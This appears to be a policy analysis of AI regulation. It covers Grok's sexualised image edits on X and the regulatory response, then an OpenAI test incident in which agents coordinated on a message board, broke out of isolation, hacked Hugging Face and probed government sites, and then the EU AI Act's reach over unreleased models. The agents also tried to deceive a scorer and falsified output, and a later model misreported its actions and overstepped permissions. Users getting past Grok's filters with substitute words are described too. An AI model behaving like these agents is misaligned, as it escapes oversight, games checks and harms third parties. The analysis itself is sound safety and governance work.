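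Fontana and colleagues found a share of 3%, but they used a narrower definition, so their figure is not evidence of a further fall. They used an AI model to check about 50,000 public conversations for a request to sexualise a real person and an image that complied, and people then checked the model's work. The model could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, possibly because users or X had deleted them. If all of those had been abusive, the share would be nearly 6%. The abuse continued throughout the five weeks, with about 40 cases a day in the sample alone. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

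X's restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, and nobody has published a before-and-after count for either. AI Forensics found that people could still use Grok there to make sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. It also examined 2,000 conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of what it analysed showed nudity or sexual activity. Some users probably moved there from X. Moving the abuse into a private app still spares some victims, because the picture no longer appears automatically under their photograph, but a user can save it and post it elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem persisted.

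### Regulators, publicity and money

X also faced pressure from outside government. Victims and journalists had been protesting for days before the paywall, advertisers could withdraw their money, and Apple and Google could remove the app from their stores. Part of the surge was also a fad that might have passed anyway. All of this happened within about two weeks, and none of the counts separates the effects of these influences.

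The best evidence that law had an effect is that X blocked images country by country. Pressure from advertisers is unlikely to explain this, since an advertiser embarrassed by an image has little reason to care whether it is illegal in Britain. TechSpot reported that X applied the block in Britain to comply with a law against creating such deepfakes without consent. But the paywall and the ban on edits through Grok's account also covered the United States, where Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) found little government intervention. X may have applied these measures there because of pressure from foreign regulators or concern about its reputation. The law therefore probably determined where the strictest block applied, but how much it contributed to the other restrictions is unknown.

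Regulation did not prevent the surge, although X already had legal duties to do so. Britain's rules on illegal content had applied since March 2025, and the Digital Services Act required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. The duty to assess risks did little while X could leave Grok out and nobody made it redo the assessment. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that regulation can reduce a harm already under way than that it can prevent one.

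### Why nobody had to understand the model

X met none of Yampolskiy's three conditions for control with Grok, but it did not need to meet them for regulation to reduce the harm. Ofcom knew which company to write to. Grok's account posted the images publicly, so anyone could see and count them. X could turn off image generation for most users within a day.

X never removed the feature, but tried to block abusive edits and allow the rest. Such filtering depends on control over what Grok produces, whereas switching the feature off does not. Conger and colleagues found that the filter mostly stopped Grok from putting women in bikinis on request, but Grok still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Many of the users studied by Fontana and colleagues made small, successive changes to clothing, pose or the transparency of a fabric. The same paper cites an audit by Lefkowitz of 43 incidents,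 in which users got past the safeguards with substitute words. To prevent all such images, a regulator would have had to require X to switch off the editing of photographs of people, which would also have stopped a great many harmless edits.

The other gap was legal. Ofcom can examine whether X let illegal images spread, but MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reported that the Online Safety Act limits Ofcom's power over images created by standalone chatbots. AI Forensics found a similar gap in the Digital Services Act. Legislators can close such gaps without any advance in computer science, and the EU has tried. Since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026)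 explains that the ban also covers general chatbots unless they have adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### Image tools without a switch

On the morning the EU's new ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites, which offer to undress people in photographs, were still accessible in Germany and Italy. They had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Mantzarlis's team tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image free of charge. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) adds that the tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. One day is too short a trial for any law, but unlike X, many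 of these sites are small and offshore and have little reputation to lose.

Mantzarlis found that they do rely on bigger firms, such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal duty of care for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars. That would give regulators known firms to deal with again.

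It would not reach a person who runs an image model at home. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Someone who runs such a model themselves needs no website, so there is no account to suspend and no host to contact. Openly released language models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro raise the same difficulty for other harms. Under the EU's rules, Koever notes, someone who strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system. This is fairer than blaming the original developer for every misuse, but the police must first find the person who removed the safeguards, and usually they will have no leads until a picture circulates.

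A new American law specifically on this abuse did not suppress activity on three forums where people make such images, according to research by Cuevas and Ribeiro that Fontana and colleagues cite. The law may still help victims get pictures removed, since platforms in the United States now have to take them down within 48 hours. Britain has the same deadline, but Shultz and colleagues point out that EU law sets none.

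### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would apply most regulation where people put AI to use, as the Grok rules did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can manage most of the risks at the point of use. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters. They call the general aim resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

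"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, the policy of restricting who may have powerful models. It argues that the policy will be hard to enforce as models become cheaper to build, and that it would concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. The Grok case supports this position. xAI is a large developer that would probably have qualified for a licence to hold the model, and the licence would not have kept the editing feature off X. Rules on the feature addressed the harm more directly.

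Resilience does less to protect the people in the pictures. An email filter can catch a fraud before anyone loses money, but a woman has no equivalent defence against a stranger with her photograph, and taking a picture down after 48 hours doesn't undo the humiliation. The best protection is to limit the tool so that the picture is never made. When the tool is an open model on somebody's laptop, the choice is between restricting the release of such models and accepting some abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would generally accept the second, and such models are already so widespread that a restriction would probably now do little to prevent these images. The same choice may not be right for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

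Critics have mostly disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will adopt AI slowly. Scott Alexander, writing with the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people adopt it much faster than the pair suppose, even in work where mistakes are dangerous. The surge on X supports the critics to some extent. xAI released image editing on a network with over 500 million users, and users had made about 3 million sexualised images before the main restrictions arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they expect slow adoption in fields such as medicine, where errors can do serious harm, and not in image editing. But then resilience has to work for consumer products without the extra time that slow adoption would provide.

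In a later article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI should not control critical systems, and that strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagree, largely about how likely companies are to do that, and legislators can't settle that question from the Grok case.

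The agent incidents of 2026, including the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face between May and July, are a harder test of whether regulation can reduce harm without control over powerful systems. Every abusive image on X began with a person's request, so X could stop the harm by refusing requests. A rule that applies only once a model is deployed comes too late if the model gets out of its test environment first. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards that a laboratory could use during testing, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and fail-safes, but these are themselves forms of control.

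## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to solve inside isolated computers, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

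OpenAI supplied most of the evidence and has an interest in how the incident is presented. The main outside check is the full report of the same investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Most of the evidence about the events of May and June, and about who at OpenAI knew of them, comes only from the company.

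### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI had cut many of its agents off from the internet but let them install software through a shared internal service that was connected to it. In May, during training, it gave some agents tasks that depended on files they could not reach. On 12 May one agent left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and began to leave their own, using the service as a message board. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

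| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Started leaving notes for one another | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent doing this and using the message board, at around this time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
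| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Security staff repaired it and OpenAI restarted the tests; the leaders responsible did not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 8 July | Rebuilt the message board and got back online | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it |
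| 13–19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July |

OpenAI connected its alert to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, informed Hugging Face, and went public the next day.

The July exercises came from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant all of the agents to work alone, but about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

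Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool the scorer, and a search for information about how the scorer worked led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

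The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test, and that nobody had altered its public models. So the harm looks limited and mostly reversible. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident was probably closer to a deviation than to a bounded loss of control, although agents with a more destructive aim could have done far more damage with the same access.

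### OpenAI's pause and a shelved model

OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights and stopped many research runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

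No authority ordered OpenAI to pause training or add the new safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. OpenAI had also concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy committed it to pausing development at that level. The policy therefore contributed to the pause, but OpenAI had written it and could rewrite it, and it applied to no other company. Days earlier, its rival Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

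On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI made this decision because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and because it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

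A legal ban on release could also have kept this model from the public, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model behind most of that attack was never released as a product.

### Public pages and attempted intrusions

Over the following weeks, outsiders found that OpenAI's agents had been active well beyond Hugging Face. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agents had used the wiki as another message board and that OpenAI had stayed quiet about it for weeks. *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (Reuters, 2026) then described unauthorised messages, which did not amount to hacking, on more than ten other websites.

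On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also visited US government websites. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, reported the company's account and the findings of an independent investigation by Transluce, a research lab. The lab's evidence appears in Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. The agents mostly read public pages, though some of their activity was aggressive, and only two cases involved an attempt to break in.

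| Websites | What the agents did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission; Census Bureau data | Read public information | OpenAI found no use of accounts or non-public information at the Commission |
| White House, Justice Department, several states and others | Collected public data aggressively, sometimes against a site's rules | No non-public data reached; some activity has no clear link to OpenAI |
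| US Department of Education | Sent over 200,000 requests for school statistics, including a crude attempt at intrusion | The attempt failed |
| Library and Archives Canada | Sent 899 requests about old divorce records, 13 of which carried an attack | The attacks apparently failed; no confident link to OpenAI |

The Education Department case is the most informative of these. According to Cable and colleagues, the requests match a question in a public test of web research, about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to pupils who had reported race-related harassment. If they are right, the agents attempted an intrusion during an ordinary research task, whereas the ExploitGym agents had been told to hack something.

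### The UN panel's reading

The UN Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 independent experts, devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), argues that three conditions for losing control were present at once. The agents had a misaligned goal, since they pursued a passing score by means that OpenAI had not permitted. They were also capable of finding unknown software flaws and pooling their work, and their environment let them do it.

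The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they do. Today's safeguards may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them, which is what the panel means when it calls the traditional model of safeguarding "unravelling". The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control. The page presenting the brief, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, explains that the brief gives no probability or date for one, and that it reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any.

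The incident fits only part of the panel's definition of loss of control, which covers directing, constraining and stopping an AI system. From 8 to 19 July nobody was effectively directing or constraining the agents, but OpenAI's staff could end the runs once they understood what was happening. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another case, in which the company noticed unforeseen failures in a long-running model and suspended internal access to it. OpenAI could stop the system in both cases, but in July it did not notice the problem soon enough, and a law can more easily improve detection than the ability to stop a system.

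### The misconduct reading

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the panel has explained the wrong thing, because the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do. They say the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak or unenforced, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route. Calling the result the agents' misbehaviour, in their view, moves the blame away from those who chose the goal, the tools and the level of supervision.

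The three also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as a record of motives. They argue that a language model produces text that is plausible given its training and input, so an agent writing about a "sacrifice" for the group does not mean it has made one. They suspect companies of using such stories to publicise how powerful their models are. They also argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour is sufficient grounds to act before contested questions about catastrophe are settled. The panel does discuss liability, but it points to difficulties over causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to pay.

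OpenAI has moved towards the panel's view. It explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later as the product of misaligned strategies. Tucker and colleagues could fairly reply that the newer explanation is also more comfortable for OpenAI's management.

### Which facts favour which reading

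Much of the record supports the charge of misconduct. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. Its staff saw warning signs in late May and again on 27 June. Recorded Future, a security company, considers the underlying techniques largely familiar from attacks by people. When OpenAI reran such tests with the software and standing instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, so the behaviour seems controllable with ordinary precautions.

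Other facts are hard to explain by bad management alone. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about in early July, and by 8 July the agents had found others. Unauthorised messages between agents became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the internal model, so training was probably reinforcing this behaviour. Similar behaviour appeared in tasks about spreadsheets and, apparently, school statistics. None of this evidence depends on taking the agents' reasoning at face value.

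The evidence on intentions is weaker. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" on the board. Tucker and colleagues are right that such text is not a confession, but it is evidence of what an agent will do next, and OpenAI's monitors rely on it for that. On concealment, about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified output, all of it in small trials. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They usually tried to deceive the automatic scorer, so the panel's worry about hidden activity for now relies more on extrapolation than its worry about goals does.

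The two readings are compatible, since a careless company can have a misaligned model, but they differ on what would be enough to prevent a repeat. The incident cannot settle this because OpenAI had left its best safeguards off, so nobody can tell how they would have performed. The isolation was on, but it failed. GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence for the panel. OpenAI shelved it a month after announcing extra alignment training, and it still overstepped its permissions more than its predecessor did. But ordinary testing caught the problem, as one would expect of a careful company under the misconduct reading.

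### Where a legal duty could have changed the outcome

Suppose that from May the law had required OpenAI to isolate dangerous tests, report incidents, admit outside auditors and pay for harm to others.

The earliest safeguard is isolating the test environment. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), a group of state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its secure environment was secure. OpenAI maintains that it had tested and validated the environment, so a vague duty to take reasonable care might have changed nothing. A duty to run hacking tests with no network connection, and with any necessary software copied in beforehand, would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face. It would not have protected the Education Department, because an agent needs the web to look up school statistics.

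Physical disconnection would also hold up best against more capable agents, because even a very capable agent cannot use a network connection that isn't there. An agent might still persuade a person to carry something outside for it. As companies train agents for more kinds of work that need the internet, they will be able to disconnect a smaller share of their tests.

By late May, OpenAI had a containment failure that a duty to report every such failure would have covered. The main benefit would have been that somebody senior at the company had to read and sign the report, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A duty that begins only when somebody suffers serious harm would not have applied, because nobody outside the company had yet reported any. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. But people can report only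 the failures they notice. They could read the notes these agents left on a shared service, and more capable agents may not leave any.

The clearest missed chance to stop the incident came on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced suspicious activity to agents that were using a message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. A legal duty to halt any test whose agents leave their assigned environment would have ended that run two weeks before the break-in. That duty alone might only have delayed the break-in, however. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI took the shared service offline on 5 July, believed it had fixed the problem, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back online a day later.

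So the law would also need to set conditions for restarting. If OpenAI had been required to explain to an outsider why its agents kept seeking internet access, as well as how they got it, someone would probably have connected the May and June observations. This requirement would help less with more capable agents. A company that blocks each route only after its agents find it will fall behind if they find new routes faster than it can block them. At some point, it may only be safe to restart with a different model.

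An outside auditor could have found the gap in monitoring at any time before July by asking which tests the monitors covered, without anyone reading a transcript. Unlike most safeguards, monitoring also leaves a model free to show its full ability, which is what such tests are meant to measure. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate is somewhat flattering, both because the company improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident and because an alert does not ensure action. The alert of 27 June reached people who then let the test run on, so an audit duty works only together with a duty to act.

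More capable agents will be harder to audit. METR's investigators already needed AI to read the transcripts, some of which contained falsified output. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) has cited reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing of the failures and that its newer GPT-6 Astra is harder to audit. A statute could secure access for auditors, but it could not make a model's reasoning readable. Auditors could still establish which tests a company monitors and who may stop them, however capable the models became.

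Once the attack began, no public authority could have intervened in time. The agents found usable Hugging Face credentials on a Friday and were running code on the company's servers the next day. Faster sharing of information about incidents might have helped a little. If every large developer had been required to check its own systems immediately after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI might have caught its agents up to three days sooner. That would have reduced only the damage to OpenAI, since the intrusion at Hugging Face had already ended.

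Liability would have taken effect last. Hugging Face would have a fairly strong claim, because OpenAI has admitted that its models were responsible and the ignored warnings suggest negligence. But the provable loss may be small compared with what OpenAI has already spent on delays, so the threat of damages probably wouldn't have made it much more cautious in May. The claim also depends heavily on OpenAI's admission. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If agents hid their origin better, a victim could be unable to identify whom to sue, and liability would then need to be backed by a duty to report.

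OpenAI chose how much to disclose and when. The Office of Representative Casar complained that the company had not said whether it had shared information about the incident with any government agency, or how often in the past year its internal models had exceeded their authorised limits. The answers would show whether what happened in July was exceptional. But these duties could have made a difference only if they had applied while OpenAI was still training and testing. Many duties under EU law apply from when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never intended to do with the model behind most of the attack.

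## The EU AI Act and models that have not been released

The AI Act follows the pattern of European product-safety law. A manufacturer must make sure that a toaster is safe before selling it in the EU, but other rules cover a fire in the manufacturer's own workshop. Likewise, most of the Act's duties begin when a company first supplies an AI product to the European market. This approach works for toasters because a prototype endangers only the people near it. But an AI agent being tested in California can break into a server in Lyon, and the Act has no rule written for that case.

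### What developers of the largest models must do

The strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could do harm across the Union. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with fifty times that amount. The law firm Taylor Wessing says that the Commission can change the criteria to keep up with the technology, and that a developer may argue under Article 52 that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and cyber offence, according to Fortune (2026).

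Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission under Article 52 and meet four further duties under Article 55 (reproduced in Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*).

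| Duty | What the developer must do | Does it depend on control of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the Commission that the model exists or is on the way | No |
| Evaluation | Test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave | Partly, since somebody has to contain the model during the test |
| Risk reduction | Assess systemic risks and mitigate them | Assessment doesn't; mitigation usually does |
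| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay | No, but somebody has to notice the incident |
| Security | Protect the model and the computers it runs on | Not against a thief; yes against the model itself |

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

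The code also sets deadlines for incident reports. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the first report may have gaps as long as the developer records them. The developer must also supply any related patterns its monitoring has found, such as data on near misses. Such data could have been valuable in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI had several near misses and no outsider knew of them. But under the code, these patterns are meant to come from monitoring after a model reaches the market.

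A breach can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so it applies to the largest developers.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the package was still being negotiated.

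### Does an internal test count?

Article 2(8) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The definitions in Article 3 have much the same effect. The duties in the table apply to a "provider", meaning somebody who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before that point.

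In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026), Zhang Ying argues that these definitions together exclude OpenAI's internal research model from the duties, or at least leave room for dispute. Zhang thinks the drafters assumed a model is a finished product. In practice, developers keep upgrading existing models, and one still "in development" may already have every ability of a mature product.

Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, concludes that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the reporting duty. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he calls this gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He points out that independent accident investigators in aviation cover test flights as well as scheduled ones. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development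 and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. An official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but can enforce them if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

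The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker argument that the Act already contains one. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and MLex (2026) reported that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that breaks out of a closed environment. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An unplanned break-in does not fit that definition well. Even if the exemption did not apply, the Commission would still have to identify someone who owed the duty, and OpenAI had not supplied the internal model to anyone. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape means the company has put it into service.

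Andrš (2026) takes a more promising route in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public, whether or not they escape. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) offers some support, explaining that a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and sells that system or puts it into service. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes an exception for purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk.

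This could matter a good deal for AI that helps build its successors, which Andrš notes is often deployed internally. But "putting into service" for a company's own use covers only use in the Union. A developer whose engineers in Dublin work with an unreleased model might therefore have these duties, while one that uses the same model only in San Francisco might not. A recital also cannot create a duty that the articles leave out, though it can help a court interpret them.

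The Act seems intended to cover development to some extent. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that companies must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release. This duty doesn't imply that developers must also report what those models do in tests.

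### Reportable this time

Maarten Herbosch and Hannes Bastians take a position between these camps. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), they argue that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

Whether OpenAI had to report the attack could depend on luck, because GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in it alongside the unreleased model. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the European market, it was a provider of that model and would have to report a serious incident involving it, even though the unreleased model carried out most of the attack. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the unreleased model, it would not have had this reason to report, although the damage to Hugging Face might have been almost identical. A company could therefore avoid the duty by keeping its released models out of its riskiest tests.

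Lawyers also disagree about how bad an incident must be to count as serious. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. OpenAI's agents often did alarming things that caused little damage. They made roughly 18,000 posts over two months on a German wiki, which they used as a message board, but nobody has shown any measurable harm. OpenAI has filed a report about the wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

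A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. It is hard to see why the wiki incident would be reportable and RubyGems not. OpenAI may simply have been more cautious in one case than in the other.

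Other European laws still apply to tests that the AI Act exempts. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that the duty to report a breach of personal data is the same whether or not a human carried out the attack. That duty protects people whose data an agent has reached, but it would not require a report to the AI Office about an agent that overstepped its limits without touching anyone's data.

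### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During the attack on Hugging Face, it had no power to open a formal investigation or impose a fine. But OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew (Foo, 2026). In Anthropic's case, its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

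The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those are not enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, who may be its best source of information about tests that developers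 do not want to disclose.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Somebody should have asked OpenAI almost exactly this in May.

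OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. In November the Commission asked further questions, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and their assessment of risks. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

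By early December the Commission had announced no finding, corrective order or fine, though four months is a short time for a case of this kind. Its questions have been good, but there is little sign yet that they have changed what any developer does. OpenAI announced its two-week pause in training on 18 August, six days before the first requests went out, so the requests cannot have caused it. The approach of the new powers may have influenced the pause somewhat, though OpenAI gave other reasons.

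### Compliance on paper

A risk assessment is less useful if the people who sign it do not understand the system. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation usually holds a company responsible on the assumption that its staff can foresee and control risks. An AI agent weakens both parts of that assumption. Its user sets a goal, but the agent chooses the means, and its explanation of that choice may be false. Knowledge is also split between the developer, who knows the model's weaknesses, and the customers, who know how they will use it.

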